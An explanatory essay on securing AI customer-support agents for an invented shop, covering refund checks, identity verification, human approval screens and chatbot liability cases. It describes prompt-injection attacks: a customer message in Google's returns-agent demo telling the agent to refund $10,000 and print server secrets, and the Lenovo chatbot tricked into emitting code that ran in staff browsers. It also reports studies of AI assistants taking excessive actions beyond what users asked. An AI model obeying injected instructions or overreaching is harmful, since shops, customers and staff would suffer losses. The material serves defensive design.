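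The caps limit losses that the other six checks miss. They have to cover every agent and every chat, so the totals should be stored in the shop's database. A person can also open several accounts, which is a reason to count refunds by payment card and delivery address too, although counting by address combines the refunds of flatmates.

When the tool refuses, it should return a short fixed reason, such as "above refundable balance". The agent can then offer the customer $80. The application could also show her the payment system's receipt directly, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of what it did.

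The model still has to work out what the customer wants and whether her complaint fits the policy. None of the seven checks helps if the refund agent can reach the payment records some other way, such as through a general tool for writing to the database.

### Google's returns agent and the $10,000 refund

In August 2026, Google published an open-source returns agent. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short Python script to calculate any restocking deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a confirmation. In Saboo and Dong's example attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000, approve the transaction itself and run a script that prints the server's environment variables. These settings often include secret keys for other services.

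Saboo and Dong assume that such a message might deceive the model, so they put three protections outside it:

| Protection | What it does | Part of the attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Applies fixed rules to messages and database commands | The $10,000 refund |
| Sandbox | Runs the agent's scripts away from the server | The theft of secret keys |
| Signatures | Tie each database record to an agent's key | Later changes to the record |

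The gateway searches incoming messages for phrases people use to override a model's instructions. It also looks for card numbers and secret keys, and checks commands that would change an order.

The gateway code printed in the post is weaker than the description suggests. Its list of suspicious phrases doesn't match the wording of the post's example attack, so the message would reach the model. One of the automated tests passes because it uses slightly different wording that the list does match.

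The rule for database commands would then stop the $10,000 refund, but only because it searches each command for the text "149.00", the price of the demonstration's order. It doesn't look up the order or compare amounts. In the invented shop, this rule would block the correct $80 refund and allow a $149 refund on the same order.

Fixed text is a fair shortcut in a demonstration with one order, but a team that copied the code would have to replace it with a lookup. The design makes that unnecessarily hard because the gateway has to find the amount inside a database command it receives as text, whereas `issue_refund` receives the amount as a number.

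Google's advice on testing is useful whatever the rules are. Saboo and Dong treat security rules as part of the product and recommend testing them automatically, so that a new prompt or model can't weaken the rules unnoticed. Their four published tests cover a leaked payment token, an attempt to override the instructions, a $10,000 refund and a correct $149 refund. A real shop would need many more, including tests for two simultaneous refunds and a second partial refund.

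The sandbox uses gVisor, software that keeps a script from directly accessing the core of the server's operating system. The script is limited to 64 megabytes of memory and five seconds of running time, and it has no network access, so it can't send secret keys to an outside server. Anything it prints still goes back to the agent, which could repeat it to the customer, so the sandbox must not contain any secrets. The version in the post doesn't copy the server's environment variables into the sandbox.

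A shop could avoid much of this risk by calculating restocking deductions in a fixed function, so the agent would not need to write and run code.

### What a signature proves

Before the returns agent saves a refund, its software calculates a fingerprint of the record and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The database verifies the signature before it accepts the record. In the design for live use, each agent has its own key, which stays inside special hardware. A separate program rechecks saved records and raises an alarm if a signature no longer matches, as it would if someone with database access changed a $149 refund to $10,000.

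A valid signature shows which agent's key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a link to the "signing identity associated with the agent". This wording is precise, because any program that gained access to that identity could produce the same signature.

The signature doesn't show that the refund was justified. If a customer tricked the agent into recording a $10,000 refund, the agent's software would sign it, the database would accept it, and the later audit would find nothing wrong. The gateway has to prevent that refund. Staff can use the signature afterwards to find out which agent was deceived and what else it approved.

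The audit code in the post also checks each record separately, so it wouldn't detect a deleted record or a second copy of a valid one. Signatures therefore don't replace the check against double execution.

The version that developers can run at home signs records with HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and verify signatures. The database could have created any signature it accepts, so a valid signature doesn't show which of the two programs wrote the record. The live design avoids this problem by using a pair of keys, of which the database needs only the public one.

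Saboo and Dong report no trial with real customers and no attack success rates. Their project is evidence that developers can build these protections, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

### What `change_email` should require

The tool has to verify that the account's owner is requesting an email change, because such a change has no equivalent of P − R.

A login at the start of the chat is weak evidence of this. Willing (2026), in *When AI Agents Take Actions*, recommends step-up authentication, which means asking for stronger proof of identity just before a sensitive action, even from someone who has already logged in. The shop's email change could then work like this:

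1. The account agent's model calls `change_email` with the new address. The tool takes the account from the session and stores the change as pending.
2. The login system asks the customer for new proof on a separate page and records the result itself.
3. The tool sends a code to the new address, which she has to enter.
4. The tool sends a notice to the existing address, with a link to confirm or cancel the change.
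5. For the next 72 hours, password-reset links still go only to the old address.
6. The shop keeps the old address on file for 30 days, so that it can reverse the change.

The customer enters her code on a separate page in step 2 so that the account agent's model isn't involved in checking it. If she typed the code into the chat, the check would depend on the model's output, and the code would remain in the transcript.

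The code in step 3 catches typing mistakes. It proves only that the person making the request can read mail at the new address, which a thief could do too.

If a thief has the customer's unlocked phone, he can read a code texted to it in step 2. A passkey would be harder to get past, because it is a cryptographic key that the phone releases only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require this check to be separate from unlocking the phone, so the thief would still have to pass it.

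NIST doesn't count codes that people type by hand as resistant to phishing, because a fraudster can trick the owner into revealing one and then enter it himself. A passkey prevents this because it is tied to the real website's domain name. NIST's guidelines also forbid comparing voices to identify people, so a shop with a voice agent shouldn't treat a caller's voice as proof that the caller owns the account.

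In step 4, the shop has to decide whether the change can go ahead if no one replies from the old address. Requiring confirmation from that address lets the owner block the change, but many honest customers want a new address because they have lost the old one. The shop could let them rely on a passkey and the waiting period instead.

Reversing an address change also needs some care. A customer might be changing her address because someone has broken into her old mailbox, and that person could click "cancel". A safer link would freeze the account until the shop has found out who owns it.

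### Official guidance for customers who are locked out

A customer who can't log in needs account recovery, which NIST treats separately from logging in. NIST writes its guidelines for US government services, but they are a reasonable model for a shop. They recognise four ways to recover an account:

- **Saved code:** the customer stores a long code when she opens the account.
- **Issued code:** the service sends a code to a recovery address already on the account.
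- **Recovery contact:** the service sends the code to someone she chose earlier.
- **Repeated identity proofing:** she goes through the original identity checks again, if the account had any.

One code is enough for an account protected only by a password. An account with two-factor login needs two codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a login factor that still works, or repeated identity proofing. A code sent by text or phone call is valid for up to ten minutes, and one sent by email is valid for up to 24 hours.

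The customer may choose which recovery address receives the code, but only from addresses the service has already confirmed. Meta's recovery tool for Instagram lacked this restriction.

NIST also requires a notice after every recovery. The notice goes to every notification address on the account, with a few exceptions for postal mail, and tells anyone who didn't request the recovery what to do. If the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the service has to send a letter too. Otherwise, a thief who controlled that address would be the only person warned.

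The guidelines let services add their own recovery methods, including contact with a support agent, if they base them on a documented risk analysis. In such an analysis, it would be hard to justify letting a support chat restore access because the customer sounded genuine.

### A precedent from phone companies

US phone companies have faced a similar problem with SIM cards, which connect a phone number to a device. In SIM swap fraud, a criminal persuades the company to move a victim's number to the criminal's phone. As National Law Review's *FCC SIM Swap and Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadline Set for Dec. 17* (2026) explains, the criminal then receives any passcode texted to the victim. Similarly, a thief who changes the email address on an account can receive its password reset messages.

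The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded with rules that require wireless companies to authenticate a customer securely before moving her number, according to the Federal Register (2023). The June 2026 edition of eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information* bars companies from relying on biographical details (such as a date of birth or home address), account information, recent payments or call records for this authentication. By the same logic, the shop shouldn't treat an order number or the $80 price as proof of identity, because both could be on a discarded packing slip.

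The rules also require safeguards that keep employees from opening a caller's private records until the company has authenticated her. A shop could apply this to its triage agent by keeping account details out of the agent's context until the customer logs in. Then the agent couldn't reveal details that would help a stranger answer the next agent's questions.

The FCC published the rules in December 2023, but in July 2024 it postponed all compliance until the White House budget office had reviewed their paperwork requirements, as tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) reports. On November 17, 2026, the FCC announced that the rules were effective immediately and that wireless companies had to comply by December 17, 2026. Wireless companies also have to offer customers a free lock that blocks SIM changes. A shop could offer the same kind of lock for email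 changes made through chat.

Other rules in the same regulations, which this delay didn't affect, require a phone company to notify the customer immediately when an address changes. The company may not send the notice to the new address or reveal what changed. An address counts as an "address of record" only after 30 days on the account. If the shop adopted this 30-day rule, a thief who changed the email address couldn't use the new one as proof that the account was his until 30 days had passed.

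The regulations don't require a phone company to send the usual notice of an account change when a survivor of domestic abuse asks to take their line out of an abuser's account (a line separation request), because the notice might warn the abuser. A shop with shared household accounts could need a similar exception.

### False claims that pass every check

Suppose the customer drops her $300 story and says that her $80 order never arrived. She is logged in, the order is hers, and she paid $80 for it. If she is lying, the checks on identity, ownership and amount won't detect it.

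The delivery record helps a little, since the carrier recorded a delivery 12 days ago and the tool could refuse claims that contradict the record. But the parcel may have been left at the wrong door or stolen. If the customer claimed that the goods arrived broken, the shop could hold the refund until its warehouse scans the return, but it can't ask her to return a parcel she says she never received.

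If 1,000 customers each make one false claim for $80, the shop loses $80,000. Each refund is correct as far as the tool can determine, and a cap on each customer doesn't help because nobody claims twice. The shop needs a cap across accounts. The following amounts assume that there are no honest claims and that the shop doesn't pay any claim above a cap:

| Limit on automatic refunds | Paid if all 1,000 claims come in one day | Paid if 25 claims come each day for 40 days |
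|---|---|---|
| No more than the customer paid | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Also one refund per customer | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Also $2,000 a day across the shop | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Also $10,000 in any 30 days across the shop | $2,000 | $20,000 |

A daily cap stops a sudden wave of false claims but not a group that stays just under the cap each day. The 30-day cap catches more fraud, but honest claims count toward it too. Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders a month, all for $80, and 1% of parcels go missing. It would owe about 100 refunds a month, or $8,000. If losses were independent, the number would typically vary by about ten, since √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10. A cap of $10,000, or 125 refunds, would rarely affect honest customers in an ordinary month and would leave room for about 25 false claims worth $2,000 in total.

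A lower cap would reduce that loss but delay more refunds to honest customers. A fixed cap would also cause problems in December, when orders and losses both rise. The shop can improve on a fixed cap by looking for links between claims, such as many accounts using the same card or device. But false claims from a few unrelated customers would still look like ordinary bad luck.

### Honest customers and exceptions

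Strict checks also turn away people who are telling the truth. Willing points out that an extra login step makes support conversations longer and may leave legitimate customers less satisfied. How strict the checks should be depends on how much harm is done by wrongly refusing a request and by wrongly approving one.

Let q be the share of a certain type of claim that is false, a the refund, and h the cost of wrongly refusing an honest customer, including staff time and lost future orders. Paying every such claim costs an average of qa in undeserved refunds. Refusing every claim costs (1 − q)h. Paying is cheaper when:

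q < h / (a + h)

If a refund is $80 and a wrongful refusal costs the shop $40, paying is cheaper as long as fewer than a third of the claims are false. But that share can rise once people learn that the shop pays without asking questions. This calculation also counts only the shop's costs, so the shop shouldn't use it to decide whether to change the email address on an account.

Any set of fixed rules will block some honest requests. A customer may ask for a refund a day after the 30-day limit because she was in hospital, or her original card may have expired. Staff could grant an exception by creating a single-use record in the approvals system with the order, the amount, the employee's name and an expiry date. The refund tool would look for that record itself and mark it as used when it issues the refund.

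An exception should change only the rule it was granted for. An employee could extend the return window or allow another payment method, but shouldn't be able to switch off the checks on identity and ownership, or the check that stops an action from running twice.

If a manager had approved $300 for the customer, her $80 refund could go through as usual. The other $220 would be compensation, since she never paid it, and the shop could send it separately under the manager's approval. If the tool found no approval, it would refuse the $220, and the agent could pass her claim to a member of staff without accusing her of lying.

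## When should a person decide, and does an earlier promise bind the company?

The shop's fixed rules can stop a refund of more than the $80 the customer paid, but they can't settle whether the shop owes her the other $220. An employee may have promised her the money and forgotten to record it. Or a broken gift may have spoiled a birthday, and a manager might think she deserves something for that. A person has to judge such cases, and the shop has to choose which ones are worth a person's time.

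### How a run waits for a person

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent another tool, `pay_compensation(order, amount)`, for payments beyond what a customer paid. OpenAI (2026) recommends human approval for actions that spend money or change a live system. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains how approval works in the TypeScript version of its Agents SDK. In the shop, it would go like this:

1. The refund agent's model calls `pay_compensation` with order 1042 and $220.
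2. The library checks the tool's approval rule. The developers can require approval every time, or write a function that decides from the values in the call.
3. If the call needs approval, the library pauses the run without running the tool and gives the shop's application a list of pending calls.
4. An employee approves or rejects the call. A rejection can include a message for the model.
5. The application resumes the same run from the point where it stopped.

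The application can store the paused run in a database, so the employee could answer hours later. Because another agent may have compensated the customer by then, the tool has to run its own checks after the approval. In its advice on security work, OpenAI tells developers to block the action if the review times out. That rule is sensible for payments too, since an honest customer would still have her claim after the delay.

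The library also lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run, after which the library stops asking about that tool, whatever the amount. An employee who approved a $10 payment this way would also have approved a $220 payment later in the same run, so the shop should leave this option out of its review screen.

The request also has to reach the right person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts on websites, asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. In a support chat the user is the customer, so the shop needs an employee to approve the $220 instead. The shop should also check that employee's login, because ServiceNow's supervised execution failed when an impersonator could give the approvals. In the return of control mode of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a person can change the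 values before the action runs, so an employee could lower $220 to $20.

### What the reviewer needs to see

In OpenAI's sample code, the reviewer sees a one-line question that names the agent, the tool and the values in the call. In the shop, the question would name the refund agent, `pay_compensation`, order 1042 and $220. These details would be correct, but they wouldn't show the employee that the order cost $80 or that the approvals system had no record of a promise.

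Coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents and file systems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

A better screen for the $220 would put the exact action first and keep verified facts apart from claims:

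| What the employee sees | Value | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Action awaiting approval | Pay $220 on order 1042 to the original card | The tool call |
| If this is a mistake | The shop probably can't get the money back | Fixed text for this tool |
| Paid and refunded so far | $80 paid, $80 refunded | Verified by the order database |
| Earlier approval | Searched, none found | Verified by the approvals system |
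| Customer's account | An earlier agent approved $300 | Claimed by the customer, message 1 |
| Agent's reason | Honouring an earlier approval | Written by the refund agent's model |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, recommends that tools make the consequences of an action clearer, including whether the action is reversible. The row about mistakes follows that recommendation.

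Showing the employee only the agent's reason would mislead her in the same way that the triage agent's summary could mislead the refund agent. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). So the shop should put the agent's reason at the bottom of the screen, if it shows the reason at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit this tendency with harmless-looking summaries. A customer could do this without access to the review screen, because the model writes its reason after reading the customer's messages.

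### How well people review requests

The best available measurement comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people with no professional software background each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

People in one group approved or rejected every action, and they let through 96 of the 238 excessive ones (40%). Each person had only 18 decisions to make, so tiredness is unlikely to explain many of these errors. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions instead and let through about 46% of the excessive ones.

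A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, although the rules should have given them more control. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

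The participants were lay people supervising a simulated assistant. Trained refund staff with a clear screen and a written policy might do considerably better. But staff also review requests all day, and the shop's customers may be trying to deceive them, which nobody was doing in the experiment. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any real support team, but a good reason not to assume that an approval step catches nearly everything.

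### How many requests to send

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every payment to a person for approval can be less safe than sending a few, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of routine requests will probably approve a harmful one too. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both called this approval fatigue a core weakness, and Microsoft proposed sending people only the actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

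Suppose a larger shop gets 300 payment requests a day that pass every fixed check, and 60 of them are for more than $100. One employee has six hours to review them. She can spend 72 seconds on each of the 300, or six minutes on each of the 60. Suppose also that ten requests are false, six for $200 and four for $50, which makes $1,400 in total. If she catches 90% of false requests in six minutes and 50% in 72 seconds, the expected savings are:

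- Reviewing everything: 0.5 × $1,400 = $700
- Reviewing only requests above $100: 0.9 × $1,200 = $1,080

Reviewing everything would save more only if she caught over 77% of false requests in 72 seconds (1,080 / 1,400 ≈ 0.77). The 90% and 50% rates are invented, so a shop would have to measure its own by slipping known test cases into the queue. If careful review caught only 60%, about what Yan's first group managed, the break-even rate would fall to 51%.

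Yan's results also complicate the argument from fatigue. The group with standing rules answered fewer requests (an average of 10.9, compared with 18) but let more excessive actions through. The groups differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that fewer requests made people careless. But cutting the number of requests may achieve little if the remaining ones are hard to judge.

Fraudsters can also keep their requests just below a threshold. If all ten false requests were for $99, the employee would see none of them and the shop would lose $990. The shop still needs its caps, and it can also send her a random sample of smaller payments. The threshold should apply to a customer's total, because otherwise someone could avoid review by splitting $220 into three payments.

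In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene. This could happen to a shop's support queue if customers' AI assistants kept resubmitting their claims, so the shop might allow only one open request per order.

### When a person takes over the chat

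In an approval, an employee answers one question and the agent keeps the conversation. In an escalation, the employee takes over the chat and inherits its context, much as a receiving agent does. She may have very little time to read that context, so the handoff record is useful to her too. Her tools often let her do more than the refund agent could, so the fixed checks should also apply to them, with exceptions going through the approvals system.

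A California law, AB 1609, may soon cause more chats to be passed quickly to human staff. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers companies with revenue above $500 million. These companies will have 15 minutes to connect a customer to a member of staff or schedule a return call, and each violation can cost them up to $5,000.

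An inherited transcript can also affect an employee's computer. In 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found a flaw in Lena, the support chatbot on Lenovo's website, that made this possible. The AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces their report. A customer could get Lena to include web page code in a reply, and Lenovo's server saved the reply with the rest of the chat. When the customer asked for a person, the employee's browser loaded the saved chat and ran the code instead of displaying it as text.

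The code could send an outsider the agent's session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. With it, the outsider could have entered the support system as that agent without a password and possibly read other customers' chats.

Lenovo's software had not removed or disabled code in the chatbot's output before saving it or showing it to staff, although web developers have known how to do this for many years. Keeping the transcript on the company's server wouldn't have helped, because the server stored exactly what the chatbot had written. The mistake was to treat the chatbot's output as the company's own safe text when a customer had shaped it.

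According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers reported the flaw on July 22, 2025, and Lenovo had dealt with it by August 18. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) lists the case as a hazard because the coverage didn't identify a breach.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

A person who takes over the chat may find that someone did promise the customer the money. In Canada, a passenger has won a dispute over what a chatbot told him.

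Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for a refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the airline refused the refund.

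British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

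Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. The link to the correct policy didn't change this, because a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the sum Rivers used for them, so Moffatt seems to have received slightly too little.

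### How much weight the decision carries

Lawyers have cited *Moffatt* widely, but it is a small-claims decision about a few hundred dollars. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but didn't give the tribunal a copy, and it provided no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with a better-prepared case might do better. Still, the reasoning is simple enough to appeal to courts elsewhere. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, say the decision isn't binding in South Africa but expect that courts there may well reason similarly.

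A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he challenged this, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue, as City News Service reports. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system can't act as anyone's agent and that its promise didn't express the developer's intent, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that Liang had shown no real harm.

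The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt spent money because of what Air Canada's chatbot told him about the airline's own refund policy on its own website. Liang lost nothing when a chatbot made a wild offer during an argument about somebody else's campus. The shop's agents are much closer to Air Canada's chatbot, but the Hangzhou ruling suggests that a company's liability for careless information may not extend to every promise its software makes.

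### Apparent authority

Under the legal rule of apparent authority, a promise can bind a company even if the employee who made it had no permission to make it, but only if the company's own conduct gave the customer good reason to think the employee did. If a shop puts an employee behind a desk marked "Refunds", customers can usually assume that he may approve refunds, whatever limit his manager has set privately. But a stranger can't acquire apparent authority just by claiming to work there. The details vary between countries.

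Whether the rule covers software is less clear. The decision in *Moffatt* didn't rest on it, and the Hangzhou court's reasoning would leave little room for it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists apparent authority as one of several arguments a customer might use, and warns companies that they may still be bound even if the chatbot lacked permission. It also suggests that the setting affects what a customer can reasonably believe. A customer has less reason to rely on a chatbot that gives opening hours on a public page than on one that greets them by name after they log in. The shop's chat is more like the second, especially if it announces that a refund specialist is joining.

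How much the shop would owe depends on which rule applies. Under apparent authority, it might owe the customer the full $300. Under negligent misrepresentation, it would owe her only what she lost by relying on the statement. That could be nothing if she just waited for the money, or perhaps $220 if she spent that much on a replacement because she expected the shop to pay.

### What the shop's log can show

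The shop should find out what happened before anyone considers the law. Its server has its own copy of every chat, and each message in that copy should be labeled with the program or employee that wrote it. The customer mentioned "the previous agent" in her first message of this chat, so the shop has to search her earlier chats too. Ordinary code can retrieve the messages and look for an approval, and an employee can read whatever it finds.

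| What the search finds | What the shop should do about the $220 |
|---|---|
| Nobody promised it in any chat, and the approvals system has no record | Refuse it, and ask her when and where she heard it |
| The triage agent wrote that she had an approved refund, but the approvals system has no record | Send it to an employee who can decide whether to honour it |
| An employee with the power to do so approved $300, and nobody has used the approval | Pay it |

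In all three cases, she can have her $80 straight away if the order meets the refund policy.

If the search finds nothing, the customer may still be telling the truth, because a member of staff could have made the promise by phone. The employee can check the call records or ask the colleague the customer names. If that colleague promised the money without the authority to do so, the case for apparent authority is stronger than it would be for a chatbot, because the colleague is a person the shop put in that job.

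If the triage agent wrote the words, the employee should read the messages that came before them. The agent may have offered the refund unprompted, or it may have repeated a figure that the customer typed first. If the figure was hers, she could hardly claim to have relied on it. The employee should also check whether the agent named an amount, because "your approved refund" on an $80 order would most naturally mean $80. Whatever the employee decides, the shop should correct the triage agent and look for other customers who received the same message.

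The search can't settle the email change, so the employee should still require the full identity check before she changes the address. The shop can choose to honour a mistaken promise of $220 at its own expense, but if the triage agent wrongly wrote that it had verified the customer's identity, the account's real owner would bear the loss.
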